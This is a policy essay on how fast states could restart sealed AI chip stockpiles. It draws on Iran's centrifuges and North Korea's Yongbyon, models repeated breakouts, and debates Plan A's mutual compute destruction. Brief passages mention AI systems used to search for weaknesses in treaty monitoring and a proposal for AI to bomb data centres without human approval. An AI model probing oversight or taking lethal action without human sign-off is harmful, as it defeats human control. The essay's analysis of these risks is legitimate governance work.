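No state has ever reopened a sealed stockpile of AI chips, so nobody can check the breakout times estimated here against experience. The closest real cases are the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. Both states agreed to seal, disable or destroy production equipment, and both later wanted to use some of it again. Experts had published forecasts of how long restarting would take, and inspectors or satellites recorded much of what happened.

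### Iran's stored centrifuges

Enrichment plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges, which are connected by pipes into groups called cascades. Heinonen's *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks* (Foundation for Defense of Democracies, 2016) reports that before the 2015 nuclear deal took effect, Iran's main plant at Natanz held 15,420 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges and 1,000 more powerful IR-2m centrifuges. The deal let Iran keep 5,060 IR-1s installed there, so it had to remove about 11,400 machines. Surplus machines from a smaller plant at Fordow brought the total in storage to roughly 13,000.

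The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed that Iran had moved the surplus Natanz machines and their pipework to Hall B of the same plant, under continuous monitoring. The equivalent for chips would be storing complete racks and their switches in a warehouse beside the old data hall.

Forecasts of how fast Iran could reinstall its centrifuges differed widely. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said in 2016 that Iran could restore its old capacity within 45 days, and Heinonen found this plausible. A year earlier, Alan Kuperman argued in the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges* that Iran could reinstall its 1,000 IR-2ms in the first two months of a breakout. He quoted David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security, who expected reinstalling those machines and some IR-1s to take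 several months. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, which defended the deal, replied that Iran had needed two years to install about 11,000 centrifuges, and that machines tend to break if technicians hurry.

Salehi's claim looks doubtful beside that record. It implies reinstalling about 250 machines a day, but Iran had averaged 15 a day over those two years. Even when removing machines, Iran managed only about 153 a day in the first weeks after the deal's adoption, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants*.

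Iran kept the machines in storage for almost four years for political reasons. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. On 7 September 2019, Iran told the IAEA that it would install more advanced centrifuges at its pilot plant in Natanz. By 25 September, technicians were refitting pipes and had begun to reinstall a cascade of 164 IR-2ms and another of 164 IR-4s, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019). Iran had moved cascades of the same types and size from that plant into storage before January 2016.

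Iran next moved a first IR-2m cascade from the pilot plant to the main underground plant, and had finished by 11 November 2020, according to Reuters' *Iran Finishes Moving First Batch of Advanced Centrifuges Underground* (2020). Arab News' *UN atomic watchdog* reported soon afterwards that the cascade's 174 machines were operating. Inspectors confirmed on 31 March 2021 that a fourth cascade had started, so Iran took about four and a half months to add three more.

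That was slower than the original installation. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* reports that Iran installed six IR-2m cascades in the same plant between February and August 2013. The slower pace was probably due more to politics than to engineering, because Iran was increasing pressure on the other parties step by step. It never reinstalled most of the stored IR-1s, so nobody knows how long the whole stockpile would have taken.

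Equipment that Iran had left running restarted much faster. At Fordow, the deal allowed two cascades to keep spinning without uranium, as they had since January 2016. On 5 November 2019, Iran asked inspectors to come the next day, when they found a cylinder of uranium gas already connected to those cascades, according to the November edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019). Chips that still serve users under an agreement would be in a similar condition.

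Iran's breakout time fell faster than Iran put its centrifuges back into service. According to JINSA (2022), an advocacy group critical of the nuclear deal, breakout time had been as short as two months in 2015 and was 12 months when Iran fully complied. Albright and Burkhard (2020) estimated it at 3.8 months as of late February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6 months. Most of the stored centrifuges had not been removed from storage by then, but Iran's stock of enriched uranium had grown to about five times the deal's limit. In February 2023, a Pentagon official put breakout time at about 12 days. Saved model weights and better algorithms could shorten breakout time for chips, as the larger uranium stock did for Iran.

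### Factories that Iran lost

Iran also had to replace centrifuge factories. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked its main assembly centre at Natanz. Months later Iran still could not mass-produce advanced centrifuges, Albright told The Jerusalem Post. He thought a newly installed cascade of 164 IR-4s came from machines Iran already had, or from very limited new production. A stockpile is therefore most valuable when its owner's factory is not working.

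Iran opened an interim assembly centre in April 2021, about nine months after the explosion, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Video Walk Through of Iran’s New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (2022). The permanent replacement, in tunnels under a mountain, was still unfinished in mid-2022, and American officials did not expect it to start operating in 2022 or 2023. In June 2021, a suspected drone strike hit a workshop at Karaj that made rotors and other delicate parts. Production there had reportedly recovered by November 2021, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2022). Iran needed five to nine months to work around the loss of each site, far less than it needed for a full replacement.

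### Arak's concrete-filled core

Iran was building a heavy-water reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium for bombs. Under the deal, technicians removed the calandria, the vessel at the reactor's core that holds the fuel channels, and poured concrete into its openings. The IAEA verified that nobody could use the calandria for a nuclear purpose again. At the Natanz pilot plant, Iran disabled one cascade almost as thoroughly by removing its rotors and electrical systems and injecting epoxy resin into its pipes.

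The deal's other parties agreed to help Iran rebuild Arak to a design that would produce much less plutonium. Work continued slowly, and the reactor had still never operated when Israel bombed it in June 2025, more than nine years after Iran filled the original core with concrete. Destroying the core prevented a quick restart, but much of the delay also came from Iran's decision not to rebuild the original design.

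Salehi said on television in January 2019 that Iran had secretly bought a second set of the tubes that inspectors saw filled with concrete. If so, Iran may have been able to replace the tubes, and destroying them set it back less than the other parties believed. Undeclared accelerators would weaken a chip agreement in the same way.

### Yongbyon from shutdown to restart

North Korea had first frozen its nuclear complex at Yongbyon in 1994. In December 2002 it demanded that inspectors remove their seals and cameras (IAEA 2002), and by late February 2003 its small reactor was running again. In 2007 USIP, an institute funded by the US government, cited this rapid restart as a reason for the next agreement to bar maintenance.

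Equipment at the same complex deteriorated to very different degrees during that freeze. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008), which includes a report by the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, one part of the fuel factory decayed so badly that North Korea abandoned the building. Hecker also judged that two larger, unfinished reactors could not be salvaged.

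North Korea shut Yongbyon down again in July 2007 and let inspectors return. At that stage the plants were only sealed, and Hecker called this "readily reversible" in a presentation published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. A few months later, North Korean workers began 12 disabling steps under American supervision. Hecker visited in February 2008 and found ten of them complete:

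| Plant | Disabling steps | State in February 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel factory | Remove three tanks for dissolving uranium ore concentrate | Done |
| | Remove seven conversion furnaces | Done |
| | Remove two casting furnaces and eight lathes | Done |
| | Bag nearly five tons of uranium powder for monitoring | Done |
| Reactor | Cut pipes in the secondary cooling loop | Done |
| | Remove the wooden interior of the cooling tower | Done |
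| | Unload 8,000 spent fuel rods | 1,440 unloaded |
| | Remove the control rod drives | Waiting for the fuel |
| Reprocessing plant | Cut the cable and remove the drive of the fuel trolley | Done |
| | Cut two of four steam lines | Done |
| | Remove the crane and door actuators | Done |
| | Remove the drives of the machines that cut open the fuel | Done |

North Korea left the work unfinished for political reasons. Workers had been unloading 80 rods a day, a rate that would have finished the job in 100 days, but North Korea cut it to 30 a day because promised fuel oil was arriving late. It also kept all the equipment it had removed.

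Hecker estimated that restarting everything would take six to 12 months at that stage, or 12 to 18 months if workers unloaded all the fuel and North Korea also gave up its fresh fuel. He expected that reversing the steps at the reprocessing plant would take only a few months. American officials thought undoing the full programme would take at least a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant*.

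In June 2008 North Korea blew up the cooling tower at Yongbyon (World Nuclear News, *Yongbyon cooling tower demolished*, 2008). Workers had already removed the tower's interior, so the explosion destroyed only the shell.

North Korea stopped disabling the site in mid-August, in a dispute over verification and its place on the American list of states that sponsor terrorism. On 24 September the IAEA (2008) announced that it had removed its seals and surveillance from the reprocessing plant at North Korea's request. Analysts thought full operation was at least several months away, according to PBS (2008). The dispute eased in October, when the United States took North Korea off the list and disablement resumed, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

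The real restart came after the UN Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch in April 2009. North Korea expelled the inspectors in mid-April and announced on 25 April that reprocessing had begun. It later said it had processed all 8,000 rods by the end of August. No inspectors were there to confirm either date, but four months is plausible. The steam plant serving the same facility ran from February to July 2021, which the IAEA judged consistent with the time needed to reprocess a full reactor core, according to UPI (2021).

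The reactor stayed off for four more years. North Korea announced on 2 April 2013 that it would restart its existing facilities, and satellite images showed steam from the reactor building in late August. Engineers had connected the reactor to the nearby Kuryong River instead of rebuilding the cooling tower.

### Forecasts compared with events

The last two columns of the table separate the time equipment stood idle from the time it took to restart once work began.

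| Equipment | Forecast | Idle before the restart | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's 1,000 stored IR-2ms | Two months (Kuperman), several months (Albright) | 44 months | Added three cascades underground, 522 machines, in 4.5 months |
| All of Iran's stored centrifuges | 45 days (Salehi) | Most stayed in storage | No full test |
| Arak's original core | Permanently unusable (IAEA) | Over nine years | Never reused |
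| Yongbyon reprocessing plant | A few months (Hecker) | 21 months | Restarted within two weeks of the inspectors' expulsion, by North Korea's account |
| Yongbyon reactor | 6–12 months (Hecker) | 69 months | Ran about five months after the announcement |
| Yongbyon cooling tower | Up to a year (chief engineer) | 58 months after demolition | River water replaced it |

The equipment sat idle mostly for political reasons, so a forecast of technical restart time couldn't predict when Iran or North Korea would restart. Neither government needed to hurry once it had decided, and Iran could probably have reinstalled its IR-2m centrifuges faster than it did.

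The North Korean times, by contrast, could be too short, because workers may have repaired the reprocessing plant before the inspectors left for good, and engineers may have prepared the river connection before April 2013. If preparations for the reactor had begun six months earlier, the restart would have taken 11 months, near the top of Hecker's range.

Hecker's forecasts were still good for estimates of this kind. He even wrote that North Korea might release the reactor's heat another way instead of rebuilding the tower's interior. The chief engineer estimated that the tower would take a year to replace, but assumed that the replacement had to resemble the original.

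The estimates for chips could also be too long. The reactor restarted in a little over half the time at the midpoint of Hecker's range. An error of that size would shorten the central estimate for complete racks from four months to just over two. One reactor can't establish a typical error, but it is a reason to take the low estimates seriously when a violator can substitute parts, such as switches from ordinary data centres.

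### Lessons for chips

Where inspectors keep removed parts matters as much as removing them. Iran stored its machines in the plant they came from, and North Korea kept every part its workers took out. JINSA lists Iran's storage among the deal's concessions because Iran neither destroyed the machines nor shipped them abroad. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022) warned that mothballing advanced centrifuges under a revived deal would let Iran rebuild its capacity faster. A chip agreement could put the scale-out switches or the racks in another country. The owner would still own the equipment but couldn't get it back by expelling inspectors.

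The abandoned fuel building at Yongbyon is also evidence for restricting maintenance. The 2007 arrangement barred North Korea from maintaining the sealed equipment, and Hecker expected this to make restarts harder each year. For chips sealed in their own hall, a maintenance ban would slow a restart mainly because the power and cooling equipment would decay. It would also make the stockpile less valuable to an owner that complied.

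Brookings argues that if Iran had destroyed its spare centrifuges, it would have demanded a factory to replace machines that wore out, and that lawful production would have made secret production harder to detect. This argument against destruction also applies directly to chips. Sealed accelerators could replace those that fail in permitted data centres, which would let the parties stop chip production entirely for several years. This works only if the stored chips fit the servers still in use.

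The greatest difference between centrifuges and AI chips is who can make them. Iran built its own centrifuges, and in September 2019 it began making rotor tubes from carbon fibre that inspectors were not monitoring. By October 2022 it was close to having 15 cascades of IR-2m centrifuges in the underground plant, or about 2,600 machines. Only about 1,000 IR-2ms from that plant had been put in storage, so most of the 2,600 must have been additional machines. Destroying the stored IR-2ms might have delayed Iran by some months, but it would not have prevented that expansion.

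Few states could replace accelerators this way, since even the United States and China depend on foreign suppliers. A country with no chip industry and no willing supplier would take much longer to replace destroyed accelerators than Iran would have taken to replace destroyed nuclear equipment.

Arak's core is a closer match for specialised chip parts, because the reactor could not run without that one vessel. An agreement might achieve a similar effect by destroying the boards with NVLink switches, which only Nvidia supplies, and keeping the accelerators. Inspectors would first have to make sure the owner had no hidden spares.

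Iran's stored IR-2ms are also weak evidence of how stored accelerators would age. Technicians have to balance a centrifuge so that it can spin at very high speed, whereas an accelerator has no rotor and the main threat to it in storage is moisture. Each centrifuge cascade can also add to a plant's output as soon as it is ready, while an ordinary training run has to wait for nearly the whole cluster. Low-communication training would narrow this difference.

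Stored centrifuges and stored chips both become obsolete. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* describes Iran's commitment to replacing the IR-1 with more productive machines, which helps explain why most of the stored IR-1s stayed in storage. A state with access to new chips might also leave a ten-year-old stockpile sealed, but a state cut off from suppliers would have strong reason to open it.

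## Repeated breakouts

A breakout doesn't have to end an agreement. Other states may persuade or force the violator to stop, and inspectors may return to seal or destroy its chips. A few years later, the same government or its successor may try again, starting with whatever remains from the first attempt.

### What carries over

The trained model is the hardest gain from a breakout to take back. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on one disk drive, so inspectors could destroy every accelerator and still miss a copy. A later breakout could resume training from a saved checkpoint, so three interrupted runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP each would add up to one run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

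Forethought expects a cheat to plan for this by continually copying its weights and research findings out of its data centres, so that it would have a head start in rebuilding if a rival destroyed the centres.

Much of the physical preparation survives too. The state now has a hall that has run at full power and a network in which engineers have already found the bad links. It knows which suppliers kept delivering and which switches it can take from ordinary data centres. Its staff have recent practice, so installing complete racks could take five to eight weeks instead of two to four months.

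The second restart is therefore usually faster, but its speed depends heavily on the terms on which the agreement resumes. The times below are rough estimates for the reference cluster. The first breakout would have taken four months with complete racks, or 14 months if the chips had been destroyed and plants had switched to other products.

| What inspectors do after the first breakout | What the state has to do next time | Second breakout time, in months |
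|---|---|---|
| Seal the cluster where it stands | Restart power and cooling, retest | 1 |
| Move the racks to a warehouse, leave the switches | Bring back and reinstall the racks | 2 |
| Move the racks and remove the scale-out network | Find another network, reinstall | 3 |
| Destroy the chips, let plants go on making AI chips | Collect new chips, install them | 3 |
| Destroy the chips, return plants to other products | Wait for new chips, install them | 13 |

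The last two rows differ because a state that rebuilt its cluster has probably already converted its plants to making AI chips. If those plants keep running, destroying the accelerators delays the next breakout no more than taking away the switches does.

Inspectors also learn from a breakout, although the violator learns how it was detected. Inspectors find out which purchases came before the breakout, where the racks went and who installed them, and they can ask for stricter terms. The reactor at Yongbyon took about two months to restart after the first freeze and about five after the second, stricter one.

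Inspectors also lose track of the chips during a breakout, because they are locked out. If a state with 100,000 accelerators hid 5 percent of its remaining stockpile during each breakout, it would hide about 14,300 over three breakouts. Inspectors would need to recount the chips before resealing or destroying any, and they could destroy only the ones they found.

### Three rounds

A simple model shows how the gains build up:

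compute per round = cluster rate × max(0, R − T)

T is the breakout time. R is the time from the first forbidden act until the parties restore the agreement or somebody stops the cluster. If R is shorter than T, the cluster never works and the violator gains nothing.

Suppose R is eight months. For sealed chips, let T be three months, halfway between the central estimates for chips powered off in place and for complete racks. For destroyed chips, let it be 12, slightly below the central estimate. The sealed chips then run for five months in each round, and the destroyed ones are not replaced in time to run at all. At 10²⁶ FLOP a month, three rounds give these results:

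| History of the chips | Months of training in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed, then resealed after every round | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Sealed, then destroyed after round 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Destroyed before round 1 and after any rebuilding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroyed before round 1, but the state rebuilds once and keeps the result | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 × 10²⁶ |

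In the last row, the agreement resumes after eight months, when the replacement chips are still unfinished. The state keeps its converted plants and half-made chips, so it needs only four more months in round two. Inspectors then seal the finished cluster, and from round three the state is no worse off than one that had sealed its chips from the start. Destroying the chips once therefore has a lasting effect only if the parties are willing to do it again.

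The benefit of destruction also depends on R, the time other states take to end a breakout. If R is three months or less, the violator can't train anything in either case, so destroying the chips has no benefit over sealing them. If R is between three and 12 months, destruction denies the violator all the training it could have done with sealed chips. Above 12 months, it denies nine months of training per round, however long the breakout lasts.

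R is harder to estimate than T because it depends mostly on politics. It may also depend on T, since governments might negotiate less urgently with a state that needed a year to rebuild. If R rose to 14 months, that state would get two months of training.

Both T and R can change with experience. If practice cut T for sealed chips from three months to two and then to one, while R stayed at eight months, the violator would train for five, six and seven months in successive rounds, or 18 in total. If other states also cut R from eight months to six and then to four, the violator would train for five, four and three months, or 12 in total. A later round gives the violator more training time than the one before only if T falls by more than R. There is no evidence on which side would improve faster, and R could rise if earlier rounds had left governments with few sanctions still to impose.

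Better algorithms could matter far more than practice. If rounds came two years apart and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, five months of training in round two would achieve as much as 45 months at round one's efficiency, and five months in round three as much as 405. A state whose cluster never works would get no benefit from these gains on its declared chips, although it could use the better algorithms on hidden ones.

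More than one breakout is quite possible over a long agreement. With an illustrative 10 percent chance each year, there would be one breakout a decade on average, and a 65 percent chance of at least one in a given decade. The forum post *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* gives the impermanence of treaties as the main reason Plan A doesn't stop AI development completely. It points out that the START nuclear treaties fell apart after thirty years, and argues that it is better for a race to start sooner under good conditions than later in chaos.

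### Answering in kind and moving first

Stored chips let compliant states respond to a breakout. In each round, a rival with the same racks could stay about a month of training behind the violator, instead of letting it train alone for five months. A state that had destroyed its chips could not respond with its own training for about a year. This matters most to a government that expects others to cheat. Such a government might refuse to join if it first had to give up its chips.

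Joining is also cheaper if chips are stored rather than destroyed, because their owners keep whatever value remains. Destroying nine-tenths of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would write off about $570 billion at the price Scher and colleagues use for an H100, though that price is probably too high for older chips.

The same stockpile rewards whoever moves first. Suppose that going first is worth L to a government, going second costs it L, and breaking the agreement costs it c in sanctions and lost trust. If it believes its rival will break out with probability p, waiting costs it pL on average. Moving first is then the better choice when L − c is greater than −pL, or

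p > c/L − 1

If c is 1.5 times L, the government moves first only if it thinks a rival breakout is more likely than not. If a first mover could also wreck the rival's sealed racks, L would be larger, and an increase of a quarter would lower the threshold from 50 percent to 20 percent. These invented values illustrate how fear of a breakout can cause one even when both governments would prefer to keep the agreement.

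If chips are only sealed, the risk of breakout returns each time an agreement is restored. The violator can also demand concessions for resealing its chips, then threaten to unseal them again. North Korea resumed disabling Yongbyon in 2008 after the United States removed the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, and a chip owner could seek similar concessions more than once. A state whose chips were destroyed would have this bargaining power only if it could rebuild.

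Destruction largely removes the reward for moving first when R is shorter than T, since the agreement resumes before anyone has a cluster. In longer crises, it favours the state that controls chip production. Suppose plants are making other products, so that the United States needs about 11 months to break out and China about 16. In each 14-month crisis, the United States would train for three months and China wouldn't train at all. With complete racks in storage, both would train for ten months, so China would have good reason to prefer storage.

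That advantage depends on help from Taiwan and South Korea. Without it, the United States might need about 25 months to get a working cluster, so in a 20-month crisis only China would have one. Destroying stockpiles would therefore shift some of the incentive to move first from the warehouses to Taiwan. Both countries would have a stronger reason to secure foreign chip plants, or to cut the other off from them, before a crisis begins.

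### Plan A's threat to destroy data centres

Another way to discourage breakouts is to threaten the violator's chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which rivals would preventively sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. Plan A's "mutually assured compute destruction" is a similar threat, but the two sides would arrange in advance for each to be able to destroy the other's chips.

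Plan A would rely on both the chips' "continue" codes, which work as kill switches, and the location of new data centres in Mongolia and Canada. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the foreign sites are a crude backup in case somebody hacks the codes. In a conflict, China could seize the American sites and the United States the Chinese ones. He expects that staff would destroy their own chips before the other side arrived, and that this would carry less risk of a world war than missile strikes on data centres outside Washington.

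In terms of the three-round model, Plan A tries to make destruction after round one automatic and mutual. Kokotajlo's reason is that a state one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033, because it would have many more chips.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the arrangement could cause the crisis it is meant to prevent. Nuclear deterrence relies on forces that can survive a first strike and hit back. Data centres that a rival can easily destroy are more like hostages, so each government might seize or sabotage the other's before it lost its own. A false alarm could also lead a government to do this. Sealed stockpiles at known addresses have the same weakness, although losing them would do much less economic damage.

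### Forethought's objections and the replies

Detection may be too slow. Forethought argues that with so many chips available, an intelligence explosion could be over within days. A cheater would also try to defeat the monitoring first, perhaps by using millions of AI systems to search for weaknesses in it. Forethought proposes building safeguards into AI systems worldwide so that they refuse to help with this.

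Kokotajlo relies on public logs instead. Under Plan A, research data centres would publish their activity as it happened, for rival companies, foreign governments and academics to read. He contrasts this with monthly audits, which leave a company free to do as it likes between visits. Public logs should catch a project that openly breaks the rules, but they would work less well against the cheater Forethought describes, which would falsify the logs before it started.

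Even after detection, destruction could take too long. The violator might have disabled the kill switches, and it could fly in troops to defend its data centres while disrupting the other side's forces. Forethought suggests keeping each country's military away from any country that hosts its data centres.

More participants would make the deal harder to enforce. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres might be within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China. The United States could then no longer destroy all of Europe's chips by itself. It would have to trust China to destroy the rest, but China and Europe could instead break the deal together.

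Kokotajlo recommends using both kill switches and foreign sites, since either might be enough alone. He expects hard bargaining over who gets the power to destroy what, and thinks the arrangement could quite plausibly fail because of it. Host countries would also gain some of that power, which he considers a reason for them to take part.

The blogger Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who notes that the scheme would let any one of two to five actors start a "global compute winter". Buterin still prefers this shared power to destroy over a system in which a few actors could cut off their opponents and exempt themselves.

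Forethought worries most that a state would decide not to punish a violation. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps a state from attacking, as intended. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage a state from punishing a violation. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres in response, China would lose its own. China's losses would be certain and immediate, and accepting them wouldn't win it the race, since the United States could already have copied its model weights out of the data centres.

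The economic damage from carrying out the threat would also grow over time. Forethought says it would destroy most of the physical economy, because the threat also covers chip plants and robots. Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and Forethought expects far greater pressure against a decision this large.

Kokotajlo replies that the high cost is deliberate, because governments should use the threat only to prevent something worse, and certainly not in a quarrel over tariffs. They would use ordinary diplomacy for lesser dangers.

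Kokotajlo accepts that someone might call the bluff. In his example, a new American president strongly favours AI, some American companies say they can now see a very safe path to superintelligence, and other countries are doubtful but not frightened enough to wreck their own economies. The United States then goes ahead. He still thinks this is better than today's race, because the world would have had several slower years to study the risks, and the other countries would have judged the remaining danger tolerable.

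That is a reasonable defence of Plan A as a whole, but much of Forethought's point still holds. The threat works only against dangers that governments recognise, and Kokotajlo says his greatest concern is that regulators will approve something that is in fact very dangerous. If governments let one violation pass, the threat would be less believable the next time.

Changes of government are a likely cause of such violations. The AI Futures Project has run about ten role-playing exercises that began with the United States and China agreeing in principle to something like Plan A. According to Kokotajlo, in roughly two of them a new administration lifted the restrictions after a few years, raced to superintelligence and lost control of it. In at least one, the players had limited computing power without making research public, and had made little progress on safety in the meantime. Such exercises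 can't show how often this would happen in reality, but a ten-year agreement would span at least two American presidential elections.

Forethought suggests that AI systems could take over the decision, bombing data centres without human approval if they detected a violation. This would prevent hesitation but make false alarms far more dangerous. The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* explains that false alarms are a particular problem here because experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch.

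The same post objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before chips are destroyed. It adds that if China's economy relied less on AI chips than America's, China could gain an advantage by destroying both sides' chips even when nobody had broken the deal.

In the comments, a member of the AI Futures Project replies that the team debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better procedure. The member argues that even without one, open research and the mutual threat would improve on the present situation. The reply doesn't address a state that wants the destruction to happen.

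### The race after destruction

If both sides carried out the threat, they would then compete with the chips in cold storage. Forethought says this would leave the United States with ten times as much computing capacity as China. If the world had one million H100-equivalents in storage and both countries had halls ready for their shares, then with T at three months and R at eight, the United States would complete 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP and China 4 × 10²⁶.

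Forethought expects China to have caught up on algorithms by then, because Plan A requires companies to publish them, and most likely on chip technology as well. China would thus start the next race about as far behind in chips as before, but with much better software.

Kokotajlo agrees that nobody can "uninvent algorithms", and uses this to defend Plan A's decision to restrain software and let hardware grow. If the deal fails, governments can still destroy the extra data centres. More chips would also allow developers to use safer methods that need, say, ten times as much computing power.

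Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, which would ban new chips and data centres and let software improve slowly. A state that broke out would then have to build most of its extra capacity from scratch, which would take time even if nobody had destroyed anything. Kokotajlo calls this approach a very reasonable alternative.

The drawback is that better software would carry over from each round to the next and could leak to secret projects. Forethought would limit this by strengthening security and favouring algorithms that work well only on very large clusters or on the chips in permitted data centres. Inspectors would then have to stop violators from diverting those chips, because the software would run well on any that were diverted.
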